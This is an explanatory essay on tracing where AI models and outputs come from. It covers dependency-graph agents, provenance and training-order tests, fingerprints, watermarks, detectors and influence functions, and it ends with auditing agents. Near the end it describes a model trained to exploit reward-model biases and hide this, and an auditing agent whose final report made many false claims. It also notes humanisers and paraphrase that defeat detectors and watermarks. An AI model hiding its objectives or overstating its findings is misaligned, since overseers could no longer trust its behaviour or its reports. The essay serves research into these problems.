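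| Release | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Code, one prompt | ChatGPT Deep Research | ModSleuth, links to the release itself | ModSleuth, links at any depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 59 | 87 | 91 | 37 | 182 | 305 |
| Nemotron 3 | 156 | 75 | 78 | 70 | 237 | 613 |
| DR Tulu | 46 | 44 | 37 | 28 | 42 | 44 |
| SmolLM3 | 53 | 77 | 69 | 36 | 23 | 98 |
| All four | 314 | 283 | 275 | 171 | 484 | 1,060 |

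Adhikesaven and colleagues consider the last column the fairest comparison, because the other systems' totals also include upstream links. In that column, ModSleuth found more than three times as many links as its best competitor. If we count only ModSleuth's links to the release itself, it still ranks first overall, but last on SmolLM3 and third on DR Tulu.

Much of ModSleuth's lead comes from one release, Nemotron 3. Without it, ModSleuth's total is 447 and the best competitor's is 208, so the ratio drops from 3.4 to about 2.1. On DR Tulu, GPT-5.5 Pro found slightly more links than ModSleuth at any depth. ModSleuth seems to help when the history is long and scattered over many files, and to add little when a single capable model can read everything in one pass.

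A raw count of links is also a crude measure. SmolLM3's configuration files list its web data language by language, so a system that recorded each language separately would score higher than one that recorded the whole collection once, even though it hadn't found much more information. Individual findings are more persuasive evidence. NVIDIA used data derived from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, to train Nemotron 3 Super, and then reported the model's score on that benchmark as a headline result. For a related model, Nemotron-Cascade, NVIDIA removed training examples that came from any code repository in the benchmark. Which policy is better is debatable, but a customer comparing the two scores would want to know about the difference. Adhikesaven and colleagues also talked to developers of the original models, and report that some of the findings were new even to those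 developers.

Another finding is an inference that could be mistaken for a fact. DR Tulu's main paper attributes its training data to OpenAI models. The appendix mentions additional data from Ai2's ScholarQA system, whose code uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default, so ModSleuth links DR Tulu to Claude. The link is probably correct, but the code doesn't show whether someone changed the default.

### Who checked the links

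The verifier, like ModSleuth, ran on Claude, so the two could make the same errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the cited pages, searched the web for independent support, and marked each link as verified, refuted or unclear. Claude Opus 4.7 audited the wider set of 1,654 links that lead back from the four releases through the combined graph.

The totals exclude refuted and unclear links, so they measure how many supported links ModSleuth found but not how many unsupported ones came with them. A user would need both numbers to judge its precision. The figures for the wider set don't help, because Adhikesaven and colleagues give 1,654 as both the number of links in that set and the number of verified links. Either the verifier accepted every link, the researchers removed the rejected links before counting, or they used the word "verified" loosely, so the matching figures don't establish 100% precision.

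They acknowledge most of the other weaknesses. No complete dependency graph exists for any of these models, so nobody can calculate what share of the real links ModSleuth recovered. They defend the use of a shared model family by noting that the verifier had to base its verdicts on explicit evidence and that fixed rules constrained the process. But they concede that shared biases could remain and that a verifier from a different family would be stronger. They also didn't test an expert guiding a general-purpose agent step by step, which they expect might narrow the gap.

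The most useful missing experiment would be for a person to check a random sample of a few hundred links by hand and publish the error rate. This would take fairly little work, and for a small release it would be practical to check everything. The full graph has about four anchors per link, so the 127 links behind SmolLM3 would have roughly 500 anchors, which would take about one working day to check at a minute each.

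### Comparing a tracing system with lawyers

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) measured their system against people in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*. They argue that a dataset's own licence can't establish whether a company may use it, because the dataset may contain material from other datasets with stricter terms. They also argue that people can't trace these chains of datasets by hand at the scale of modern AI, so compliance requires AI agents.

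The AutoCompliance agent is a fine-tuned language model with 32 billion weights. One component browses the web, starting from a dataset's page, another answers questions about what the first one finds, and a third scores the legal terms. For each dataset, the agent records the licence and the sources, including any AI models or software that helped to make it, then examines each source in the same way. It grades the dataset on 18 legal criteria, such as the right to modify the data and the presence of personal information. On each criterion, the dataset gets the lowest score found anywhere in its ancestry.

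For the test, Kim and colleagues drew 216 datasets at random from the 1,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. Five legal experts looked for the sources and licence terms, compared their answers and agreed on a reference list. AutoCompliance, two commercial AI tools and a group of five lawyers then did the same tasks, with the lawyers dividing the datasets among themselves.

| | Sources | Licence terms |
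|---|---|---|
| AutoCompliance | 81.0% | 95.8% |
| Lawyers | 64.2% | 87.7% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 25.0% | 39.8% |
| Perplexity Pro | 28.2% | 22.2% |

Each percentage is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. If a dataset has four true sources, and a system reports three of them plus one wrong one, it scores 3 out of 5, or 60%. A score of 81% could come from missed sources, wrong ones or both, and these errors have different consequences for a company that relies on the result.

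AutoCompliance clearly did well, but comparing it with the lawyers and commercial tools needs some care. The lawyers matched the agreed list only 64% of the time, despite at least 20 hours of training in similar tasks. Some of the mismatches must be oversights, since the work is tedious, and some may reflect disagreement over what counts as a source, a problem Adhikesaven and colleagues also had. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned AutoCompliance on their own data, so it could learn their conventions, whereas the commercial tools had only a short prompt. Those tools also date from September 2024, so their scores don't show what general-purpose systems can do now.

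AutoCompliance took 53 seconds and cost 29 cents per dataset, while a lawyer took 40 minutes and cost $207. Kim and colleagues then examined 3,612 datasets and everything upstream of them, 17,429 items in all. At the lawyers' pace, that would take one person about 11,700 hours, or nearly six working years. They are right that nobody would do this by hand, but a company that wants to check one dataset before a product launch might reasonably pay a lawyer the $207.

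Their best-known result is that of 2,852 datasets whose own licences appeared to permit commercial use, only 605, or 21%, still did once the agent had taken their sources into account. A drop is plausible because restrictions often disappear downstream, but the exact figure is unreliable. Since the lowest score in the ancestry decides the grade, one invented source with a strict licence can disqualify a dataset, and this risk grows with the length of the ancestry. A missed source can make a dataset look safer than it is. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors spread through the chain and that they score all collected information as equally certain. The agent also found licence terms for only 8,072 of the 17,429 items, mostly because nobody had published any, and an unclear licence is enough to keep a dataset out of the commercial grade. Some of the 79% may therefore have failed because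 licence terms were missing, even though nothing in their ancestry prohibited commercial use.

The system outscored lawyers, but licensed attorneys also check all findings, according to the *About NEXUS* page on LG AI Research's public results website. The company states there that it can't guarantee complete accuracy.

### Checking a lineage against the data itself

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, use a similar approach to find where post-training datasets come from. An earlier version of the system appeared in *OpenDataArena* (2025). It divides the work among four types of agent, built on OpenAI and Google models:

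- A sourcing agent reads a dataset's page on Hugging Face and finds links to papers, blogs and code.
- Extracting agents fetch and condense those documents.
- Tracing agents pick out the datasets that actually went into the new one and ignore those that the documents mention only for comparison. For each source they record the type of derivation, a confidence level and the supporting evidence.
- An aggregation agent merges duplicates, matches informal names to exact Hugging Face identifiers, and discards links in which the source is newer than the dataset supposedly made from it.

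The system then moves on to the sources. It sends low-confidence links to a person for review. Starting from 83 popular datasets, it produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. The graph has no nodes for models, so it can't represent the annotator and the classifier in the FineMath chain as separate steps.

Li and colleagues report no overall accuracy score or human baseline. Their system sends only low-confidence links to people for review, so confident errors stay in place. At least one entry in the published tables is wrong, since it dates FineWeb, a large collection of web text, to September 2021, although Hugging Face released it in 2024. The system uses the earlier of a dataset's upload date and the date of its associated paper, so it may have matched FineWeb with the wrong paper. It also discards links whose source is newer than the target, so a date three years too early could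 make it discard real sources of FineWeb or keep false links from FineWeb to older datasets.

Li and colleagues checked some of the graph's implications against the contents of the datasets, a strength the other two systems lack. For example, the graph showed that Caco-1.3M, a dataset for training models in mathematics, draws on two datasets that include problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark. They searched Caco-1.3M for exact copies and found 1,672 of the benchmark's 4,406 problems, so training on the dataset exposes a model to 38% of the test. The graph also showed that the dataset open-instruct-v1 includes another dataset twice, once directly and once through an intermediate, and an exact comparison put the redundancy at 46%.

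The search gives better evidence than a second model's opinion of the same documents because it is mechanical, uses different evidence, and could have come out negative. It doesn't prove that the problems took this route, since they could have reached Caco-1.3M some other way, and it misses any that someone had reworded.

The results also count against one of the paper's own conclusions, that contamination in a dataset inevitably spreads to everything built from it. Light-R1-SFTData has a contaminated ancestor too, but contains only 2.8% of the Omni-MATH problems. Developers filter and sample data as they build, so a graph that records only which datasets were built from which can't show how much contamination was passed on. Investigators can still use the graph to decide which datasets to search first, which saves a lot of work compared with checking every dataset against every benchmark.

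### Declared and true dependencies

All three systems reconstruct the history that developers have declared, which can include false links or omit real ones. The DR Tulu link may be false if someone changed the default setting. The FineMath cards can't both be right if they describe the same classifier. Documents can also go out of date. After training one version of Olmo 3, Ai2 replaced some of the scientific papers in the published dataset with removal markers, so the dataset now available under the same name differs slightly from the one the model was trained on.

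Omissions are the larger problem. Adhikesaven and colleagues expect the gap between their graphs and the true ones to be largest for closed or partly disclosed models. Li and colleagues say their system can't recover a source that a dataset's creators forgot to mention or chose to hide. Neither team can estimate how many dependencies are missing, because the developers didn't publish the evidence that would reveal them.

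Comparing companies by the size of their graphs is risky because the graphs include only documented links. ModSleuth found 613 links for Nemotron 3 and 98 for SmolLM3. The difference partly reflects how NVIDIA and Hugging Face built their models, and partly how much each release and its upstream sources document. A company that published nothing would have an empty graph. If customers or regulators treated long dependency lists as a warning sign, they would reward secrecy and give developers who now publish their training scripts a reason to stop.

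A developer can hide a dependency simply by leaving it out of the public documents. An investigator would then have to look for traces of it in the model's weights or outputs.

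## Inferring where a model or an output came from when records are missing

Suppose a startup sells a language model that it says it trained from scratch, but a larger company suspects the startup fine-tuned one of the company's open-weight models. The startup's documents list no parent model, and nobody outside the startup has a training log. The company can still send the model questions and study the answers. If the startup has published the weights, the company can also compare them with its own model's weights.

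Most methods for inferring origin without records are statistical tests that ordinary software can run. An AI auditor could choose the test, pick the models to compare, run the code and explain the result. It could make a mistake at any of these steps, even if the test is sound. Researchers have evaluated many of the tests but seem to have published little or no evidence on how well an AI auditor runs them unaided.

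### Is one model derived from another?

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a fine-tuned model and its parent tend to give many of the same answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on this fact. It needs only black-box access, which means that the tester can send the model text and read the replies but can't see its weights or training data. The test has four steps:

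1. The tester draws short random prompts and leaves out any with an obvious continuation. Nearly every model would continue "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement on that prompt is no evidence of descent.
2. The tester sends the prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of control models. The controls do similar work to the possible parent but are not ancestors of the suspect.
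3. Software calculates how often the suspect produces the same next token as each of the other models.
4. For each control, a z-test, which is a standard way to compare two proportions, checks whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent more often than with that control.

The similarity of two models f and g over T prompts is simply the share of prompts on which they agree:

```
similarity(f, g) = (number of prompts where f and g give the same token) / T
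```

No fixed level of similarity proves descent, so the test needs controls. In an invented example, the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 40% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 33%. If the possible parent and the control were equally similar to the suspect, the possible parent would still lead by at least 7 percentage points about 6 times in 10,000 by chance. With only 100 prompts, that would happen about 15% of the time.

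These probabilities are called p-values, and a tester who runs many comparisons will get some small ones by luck. Nikolić and colleagues therefore apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls and an overall error limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next smallest at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The test reports descent only if every comparison passes. The correction is stricter than necessary when there is only one possible parent, because that parent has to beat every control anyway, but a tester who tries one possible parent after another needs some correction. For a suspect with many possible parents, the researchers find the most similar model in the pool, stop if it is a control, and otherwise test it against all the others.

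The experiments covered two collections of Hugging Face models, over 600 in total, with 30 million to 4 billion weights each. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90–95% and recall was 80–90%. When the tester had one specific parent to check, precision was close to 100%. Choosing more informative prompts gave similar results with about 500.

Precision unexpectedly fell as the number of prompts rose, because the extra prompts also revealed weaker similarities between models that were not parent and child. The 5% limit covers only errors due to chance in choosing prompts, not errors that occur because two unrelated models are similar, for example because both learned from the same medical texts.

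The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision dropped to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which contained many specialised models. If the only controls for a coding model are general chatbots, any other coding model will look related to it. An AI auditor could work out what a suspect model is for and search for suitable controls. But it could also keep changing the controls until the result was significant and report only the last attempt. To prevent this, the person in charge could fix the controls and prompts in advance and keep a log of every run.

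Precision may also be lower in routine screening than the published figure, because 383 of the 531 models in the larger collection were real derivatives. A company that checked hundreds of mostly unrelated models would have far more chances to raise false alarms. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to avoid detection. *Stemma* (2026) makes the same assumption for a newer black-box test. Such tests may work well on models from careless or honest developers, but a startup that wanted to hide its model's parent might be harder to catch.

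### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Their test avoids this problem by using the random order in which a model saw its training examples, which independent developers wouldn't share.

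Models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. If a company shuffled its data before training, its model will tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to the later examples, and a fine-tuned copy will inherit this pattern. To check whether a suspect model is such a copy, a tester measures the probability it assigns to each example and calculates whether the probabilities rise with the example's position in the company's training order. A model trained independently on the same documents in a different order should show no such trend.

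The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a test with enough examples can distinguish them from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open research models. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most 1 in 100 million. In three of the weakest results, the fine-tuning that hid the parent model also made the fine-tuned model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

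The test also exposed an apparent error in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model. According to the documentation, the model was trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found overwhelming evidence that it was trained on the version with duplicates. A system that reads documents, such as ModSleuth, would have repeated the error and cited the documentation as evidence.

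A positive result is strong evidence that the suspect depends on a particular training run, but it may not show how. The startup might have copied the weights or trained on text that the original model wrote, since that text can also carry faint traces of the training order. The main practical obstacle is that the tester needs the ordered training data, and few companies publish theirs. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some documents, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check a claim.

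### Fingerprints in weights and behaviour

A tester who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Training starts from random weights, and *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes how this start leaves a pattern of biases toward certain outputs. The patterns of related models correlate only weakly, but more than those of unrelated models, so a statistical test can separate the two groups.

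*modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that compares samples of models' weights. The developers tested it on 13 models with well-documented parents and 107 pairs of models with no known relationship. They did not treat the parent listed in a model's Hugging Face tag as the correct answer, because the tool is meant to check that tag. By design, the tool abstains in some difficult cases, such as when a model has been enlarged by adding layers. This is sensible, because a forced yes or no would hide the difference between evidence against descent and a lack of evidence.

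A behavioural fingerprint summarises how a model responds to a fixed set of inputs. *LLM DNA* fingerprinted 305 models by giving them the same 600 questions. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a random projection compressed all of a model's numbers into a short list, the fingerprint. The researchers used the distances between fingerprints to draw an evolutionary tree, and report previously undocumented relationships between models.

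This method relies partly on AI, because the embedding model determines which answers count as similar. A tree-drawing algorithm will produce a tree from almost any set of distances, but a tree can't show when a model has several parents or when models have learned from one another's outputs. The undocumented relationships are therefore good candidates for further checks, but the tree doesn't establish descent.

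### The Nemotron and Qwen study

Chang and colleagues applied both kinds of fingerprint to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen weights. Cisco's tool compared models using five measurements of their weights. VAIL's tool ran the models on fixed inputs and summarised how the inputs related to the outputs. Cisco and VAIL were each evaluating their own technology, so both had an interest in showing that fingerprints work.

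For each Nemotron model, Cisco's tool found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. Among the 22 Nemotron models with documented Qwen weights, an average of 20.9% of these neighbours were Qwen models. Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalogue, so the enrichment was:

```
20.9% / 12.0% = 1.74
```

In other words, about three of the 15 neighbours were Qwen models, whereas a random selection would contain slightly fewer than two. The 95% confidence interval for the enrichment, a measure of statistical uncertainty, was 1.46 to 2.02. For all 37 Nemotron models together, enrichment was only 1.27, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.56. This interval includes 1, the value expected if Nemotron had no special similarity to Qwen.

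VAIL's tool, which used the 100 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 1,159 models, showed a similar pattern. Enrichment was 1.89 for the Nemotron models with Qwen weights and 1.46 for all Nemotron models.

| Documented source of the weights | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco: average (range) | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
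| Llama | 0.0% (0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Share of Qwen in the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The averages follow the documented ancestry in both columns, and Chang and colleagues calculate that random labels would produce such a clear ordering at most about twice in 100,000 tries. However, the neighbour count reveals little about a single model. With Cisco's tool, models built on Qwen weights and models built on NVIDIA's own weights both had between one and five Qwen neighbours out of 15, so a Nemotron model with three could belong to either group.

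NVIDIA's own models were no closer to Qwen than the catalogue average when compared by weights, but somewhat closer when compared by behaviour. Training on Qwen-generated text could explain this. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility but can't separate it from differences between the two catalogues and tools, or from chance.

The study also doesn't prove descent, since shared training data or a common teacher could explain a resemblance. The researchers took each model's ancestry from NVIDIA's documents, so they showed that fingerprints agree with those documents on average, which is easier than discovering an undeclared parent. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because several of the Nemotron models are variants of one another and so aren't fully independent evidence.

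Cisco's own standard accepts a claim of descent only if it is supported by official documents that name the parent and the method, verification of the model files, or an authoritative outside analysis. An AI auditor that wrote "this model descends from Qwen" based on an enrichment figure would be claiming more than the people who calculated the figure did.

### Watermarks in text and images

An investigator trying to find out which model wrote an essay usually has only the text, which provides far less evidence than asking a model thousands of questions. A watermark makes identification easier because the developer plants a signal in advance.

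*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that a text watermark is added as the model chooses its words. In SynthID-Text, Google's system, the model draws several candidate tokens at each step. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine a score for each candidate, and candidates with higher scores tend to win a small tournament that picks the next token. The resulting text reads normally, but anyone with the key can recalculate the scores and check whether their average is suspiciously high.

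This check can be a simple statistical test. *TextSeal* (2026) gives the formula:

```
z = (S − N × m) / (s × √N)
```

Here S is the sum of the scores over N tokens, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a token's score in text without a watermark. In a simplified system where each token scores 0 or 1 with equal chance, m and s are both 0.5. If a 400-token text scores 230 in total instead of the expected 200, z is 3, and a text without a watermark would score at least this high about once in 740 cases. For a 100-token text with the same average score, z is only 1.5, which chance alone would match or exceed about once in 15 cases. A detector that flags texts with a z of 3 or more would still wrongly flag about 14 out of 10,000 essays that people wrote themselves.

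Google's framework also offers a trained detector. *TextSeal* doesn't use it because the detector doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate, which matters if a positive result could lead to an accusation.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Nemecek and colleagues report that Anthropic now marks all text from Claude models released after the August date. Because outsiders had no tool for testing either company's text system at the time, the researchers tested the open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text on two other models. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than rerunning the model with different random choices did. The detector did little better than guessing on computer code, because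 code often leaves the model only one sensible next token.

A text watermark usually remains detectable after light editing, but a thorough paraphrase removes it. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing erased the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which a SynthID detector had found one. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%) that had never contained one. The paper tested a version of SynthID from a research toolkit, so Google's deployed system may do better. Still, the results show that a detector's real false-positive rate can differ from the one its users expect.

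Images generally offer more room for a hidden signal. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's SynthID detector on images from social media posts while the company was rolling out the watermark. The detector flagged none of the images that weren't made with AI. It also flagged none of the 145 AI-generated images posted from 21 to 24 April 2026, but 36 of the 55 posted over the next four days. A negative result therefore doesn't prove that a person made the image.

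Detecting a watermark shows that a system with a certain key probably produced the words, but the ideas may be someone else's. Anthropic acknowledges that text written by a person and edited by Claude can also carry the mark. Anthropic says its watermark contains no identifying information, but a provider could identify customers by giving each one a different key and checking which key matches the text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside experiment could tell whether a provider does this, and recommend independent audits of how companies manage their keys.

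### Detectors trained on examples

When there is no watermark, the usual alternative is a classifier trained on many examples of human and AI writing. It scores how closely a new text resembles the AI examples. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts and on versions rewritten by Gemini 3 Flash. They also tried a general language model, GPT-5 Nano, as a detector. The results for 306 abstracts from 2013–15 are especially useful because those abstracts predate chatbots that could have written them.

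| | Pangram | GPTZero | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| AI versions missed | 19.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| AI versions missed after further rewording by a "humaniser" | 98.5% | 96.0% | 30.5% |

A humaniser is software that rewords AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. Neither trained detector flagged human-written text as AI in this sample, although zero errors in 306 cases is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1%. How often they missed AI text depended heavily on what the AI had done. Pangram missed 2.6% of the abstracts Gemini wrote from the full article, but 35.6% of those it produced by reworking the existing abstract. Whether missing a reworked abstract counts as an error depends on the rules, since a university might allow students to polish their text with AI.

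GPT-5 Nano flagged almost half of the genuine human abstracts, which may explain why it seemed to cope best with humanised text. A detector that flags so many texts will catch plenty of AI writing even if it can barely tell it from human writing. An AI auditor that judges authorship just by reading a text is therefore much less useful than one that runs a specialised detector. Language models also don't always err in the same direction. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites earlier research in which ChatGPT recognised human writing well but AI writing poorly.

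The abstracts from 2023–25 are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the originals and GPTZero 8.9%, with much higher rates in theology and political science than in chemistry. Karr and colleagues rightly avoid calling these false positives, because some authors probably used AI. They suggest that the style of non-scientific subjects raises the scores. This may partly explain the difference, but neither detector flagged any older abstracts in those subjects, so some of the newer flags are probably correct.

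Detectors may also be responding to habits that models acquire after pre-training, rather than to AI authorship in general. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that commercial detectors often classify text from base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet taught to follow instructions, as human-written. A new model with different habits could therefore lower a detector's accuracy even if nobody is trying to evade it.

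Other classifiers try to identify which model wrote a text. A customer might use one to check that a reseller is providing the expensive model it advertises. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that such classifiers become less accurate when one model continues a conversation that another began, because the second model picks up the first one's style. A long conversation can also make an honest provider's model look like a substitute if the tester compares its replies with answers from fresh conversations. Tian proposes giving the genuine model the same conversation several times and checking whether the reseller's reply stands out from its answers.

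The training-order test can also link a text to a model without a watermark. Kuditipudi and colleagues searched text for short phrases from the training data and checked whether phrases from later in training were more common. This took at least hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than an essay contains. Their second method needed much less text. They repeated the last part of a model's training with the data in a different order, then checked whether the original model assigned the text a higher probability than the retrained copies did. On a 7-billion-weight model, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of about 0.001, but in a quarter of the trials it was 0.06 or higher. Only someone with the training data and considerable computing power could use the second method.

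### When a chatbot reports the test result

A reliable detector can still mislead people if a language model reports its results. Google's Gemini chatbot lets users upload an image or video and ask whether it contains a SynthID watermark. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes a problem that the fact-checking website Lead Stories found with this feature in July 2026. Staff uploaded AI-generated and genuine files in pairs to four separate chats. Each time, Gemini repeated its conclusion about the first file when asked about the second, even though a graphic suggested that it was contacting the detector for each file. As a result, a real video could appear to be fake and a fake one real.

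Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and the website's own tests appeared to confirm this. Nobody has published the cause. Schenk suspects that Gemini confused the results between calling the detector and replying. This fits the pattern, because a fault in the detector probably wouldn't depend on the order of the uploads. An AI auditor that runs provenance tests could make the same kind of mistake, so its report should include the detector's raw output and the file's hash. A person or simple program can then confirm that each result belongs to the right file.

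### Which training data shaped an answer?

Suppose the chatbot that keeps recommending one brand of medicine writes, "Most pharmacists suggest this brand for mild pain." An investigator with the training data can look for that sentence. Ai2 has built a tool for this, OLMoTrace, which works with its own Olmo models because Ai2 publishes their training data. In outline, it works like this:

1. Software prepares an index of the training text, much like the index of a book, so that it can find any phrase quickly.
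2. It looks for the longest passages in the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data.
3. It keeps the longer and more unusual passages, because a phrase like "on the other hand" appears almost everywhere.
4. It shows the documents that contain each passage, with the most relevant ones first.

This is an exact search, so any match it finds is in the data. But a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model might have learned the claim from many other pages and written the same sentence without that document. A document in French or a differently worded advertisement could also have shaped the answer without sharing a long phrase with it.

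To show that a document caused an answer, the investigator would ideally train the model again without the document and see whether the answer changed. Doing this for millions of documents is impossible in practice. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. They estimate how the model's error on an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more:

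```
influence(d, a) = − gradient(a)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × gradient(d)
```

The error, usually called the loss, is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. The gradient for document d lists how the loss on that document would change if each weight rose slightly, and the gradient for answer a does the same for the answer. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients of the whole training set change as the weights change. Multiplying its inverse, H⁻¹, by the document's gradient and reversing the sign gives an estimate of how extra emphasis on the document would move the weights. The small T means that this list of movements is multiplied entry by entry with the answer's gradient and the results are added up, which gives the change in the loss on the answer. A negative influence means that the document made the answer more probable.

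For example, suppose a model has one weight and learns the average of its training data. The data are 2, 4 and 9, so the weight is 5. The loss on a number is half the squared distance between it and the weight. To calculate how the 9 affected the loss on 6, we need the gradients for both numbers, which are 5 − 9 = −4 and 5 − 6 = −1. H is 1, so the influence is −(−1 × 1 × −4) = −4. It is negative because the 9 pulled the average towards 6, which lowered the loss.

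Dividing by the number of training examples, three, and reversing the sign gives the predicted effect of removing the 9, an increase in loss of about 1.3. Actually removing it lowers the average to 3 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 4.5, an increase of 4. The formula predicts the right direction but badly underestimates the size, because it assumes a small change and removing one of three examples is a large one.

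A language model has so many training documents that removing one is a small change, but the formula also assumes that training has settled at a single best set of weights, which is rarely true of large neural networks. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The result is therefore an estimate of a causal effect and needs checking against retraining, at least on a smaller model or for the last part of training.

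Even a perfect estimate of each document's influence could mislead. If forty pages contain the same advertisement, removing any one might change almost nothing, so each would have an influence close to zero, but removing all forty could eliminate the recommendation. An AI auditor could read the documents that the search and the influence scores identify, group those that make the same claim, and propose which groups to remove. If it attributes the answer to an advertisement because the two sound similar, it is guessing, and a language model can easily write a convincing account of a wrong guess. The investigator can test the guess by retraining the model without the group, then comparing the result with a model retrained without a random group of the same size.

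All of this requires access that outsiders seldom have. Hohensinner and colleagues note that researchers can link parts of a model to its sources only if the developer discloses both the weights and the training data. If the model is closed, an outsider who finds a sentence from the chatbot's output on a public website can't be sure the page was in the training data.

| Question | Access needed | Method | What a positive result proves |
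|---|---|---|---|
| Is model B derived from model A? | Answers from A, B and control models | Black-box similarity test | B resembles A more than it resembles the controls, which suggests descent |
| Is model B derived from model A? | Weights of both models | Weight fingerprint | The weights are unusually similar, which is stronger evidence of descent but may still need documents to confirm it |
| Does model B depend on A's training run? | A's training data in order, and answers or probabilities from B | Training-order test | B is very unlikely to be independent of that run |
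| Did a certain provider's model write this? | The text or image, and the key or the provider's detector | Watermark detection | A system with that key probably produced or edited it |
| Did some AI model write this? | The text | Trained detector | The text resembles the detector's examples of AI writing |
| Does this passage appear in the training data? | The training data | Text matching | The passage is in the data |
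| Did this document cause the answer? | Weights and training data | Influence function | The document probably made the answer more likely, if the approximation holds |

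## Testing a model's behaviour with auditing agents

Finding out how the medicine chatbot behaves now requires talking to it, because tracing where its preference for one brand came from doesn't show this. An auditing agent can hold hundreds of conversations with it at once.

### How an audit proceeds

An agent auditing the chatbot might work like this:

1. It forms a hypothesis, either from a first round of ordinary questions or from a person's instructions. Here, it might suspect that the chatbot recommends the brand even when the medicine would be dangerous.
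2. It writes scenarios that would reveal the flaw. One simulated patient mentions an allergy to the main ingredient, and another asks the same question without mentioning an allergy.
3. It plays the patients. If the chatbot normally uses a tool, such as a pharmacy database, the agent can also make up the tool's replies.
4. The agent or a separate judge model scores the answers.
5. The agent follows up on surprising answers, ideally by changing one detail at a time.
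6. It writes a report that links each finding to the conversations behind it.

Anthropic released the log of a 781-turn run in which an agent investigated a model with a hidden objective. Researchers had trained that model on invented studies about the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. The model learned to exploit these supposed biases, for example by promoting bottled water or adding the atomic numbers of chemical elements, and to hide this.

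The agent kept notes in a file and began by asking the model ordinary questions. By turn 30 it suspected a commercial bias. Around turn 126 it searched the training data and found more than 175 matches for the model's odd habits, along with a fictional Oxford study that described them. It corrected its explanation within a few turns. Much later, it searched by meaning instead of exact wording and found descriptions of at least 25 more habits.

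The run counted as a success because the agent found the flaw it was looking for, but its final report went far beyond the evidence and made many false claims. The report lists 139 behaviours, including near-duplicates such as promoting bottled water in general and promoting it in travel advice. Because the model also put atomic numbers into answers about beekeeping, the agent concluded that its training data contained coordinated false material on beekeeping and many other subjects. A simpler explanation is that the model applied one habit everywhere. The agent also listed the model's belief that the year was 2025 as a symptom, although Anthropic published this work in July 2025.

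### Why researchers implant flaws

If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, the model may be fine or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers can tell which only if they already know whether the model has a flaw, so they train a flaw into a test model and count how often auditors find it.

Anthropic first gave the model with the hidden objective to four teams of human researchers. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send it text, did not. But a person can audit the model only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and few experts are available. An agent can start over hundreds of times with no memory of earlier runs, so researchers can give some runs an extra tool and measure whether the detection rate goes up.

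### Anthropic's three agents

In July 2025 Anthropic published results for three agents with different jobs.

| Agent | Job | Tools and method | Result | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the root cause of an unknown flaw | Chat, searches of the training data, tools that read the model's internal activity | Found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs and 42% of pooled ones | Fixates on an early hypothesis, loses track during long investigations |
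| Evaluation builder | Test how often a model shows a named behaviour | Designs, codes, runs and analyses its own tests | 88% of runs produced a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it | Struggles with a few subtle or rare behaviours |
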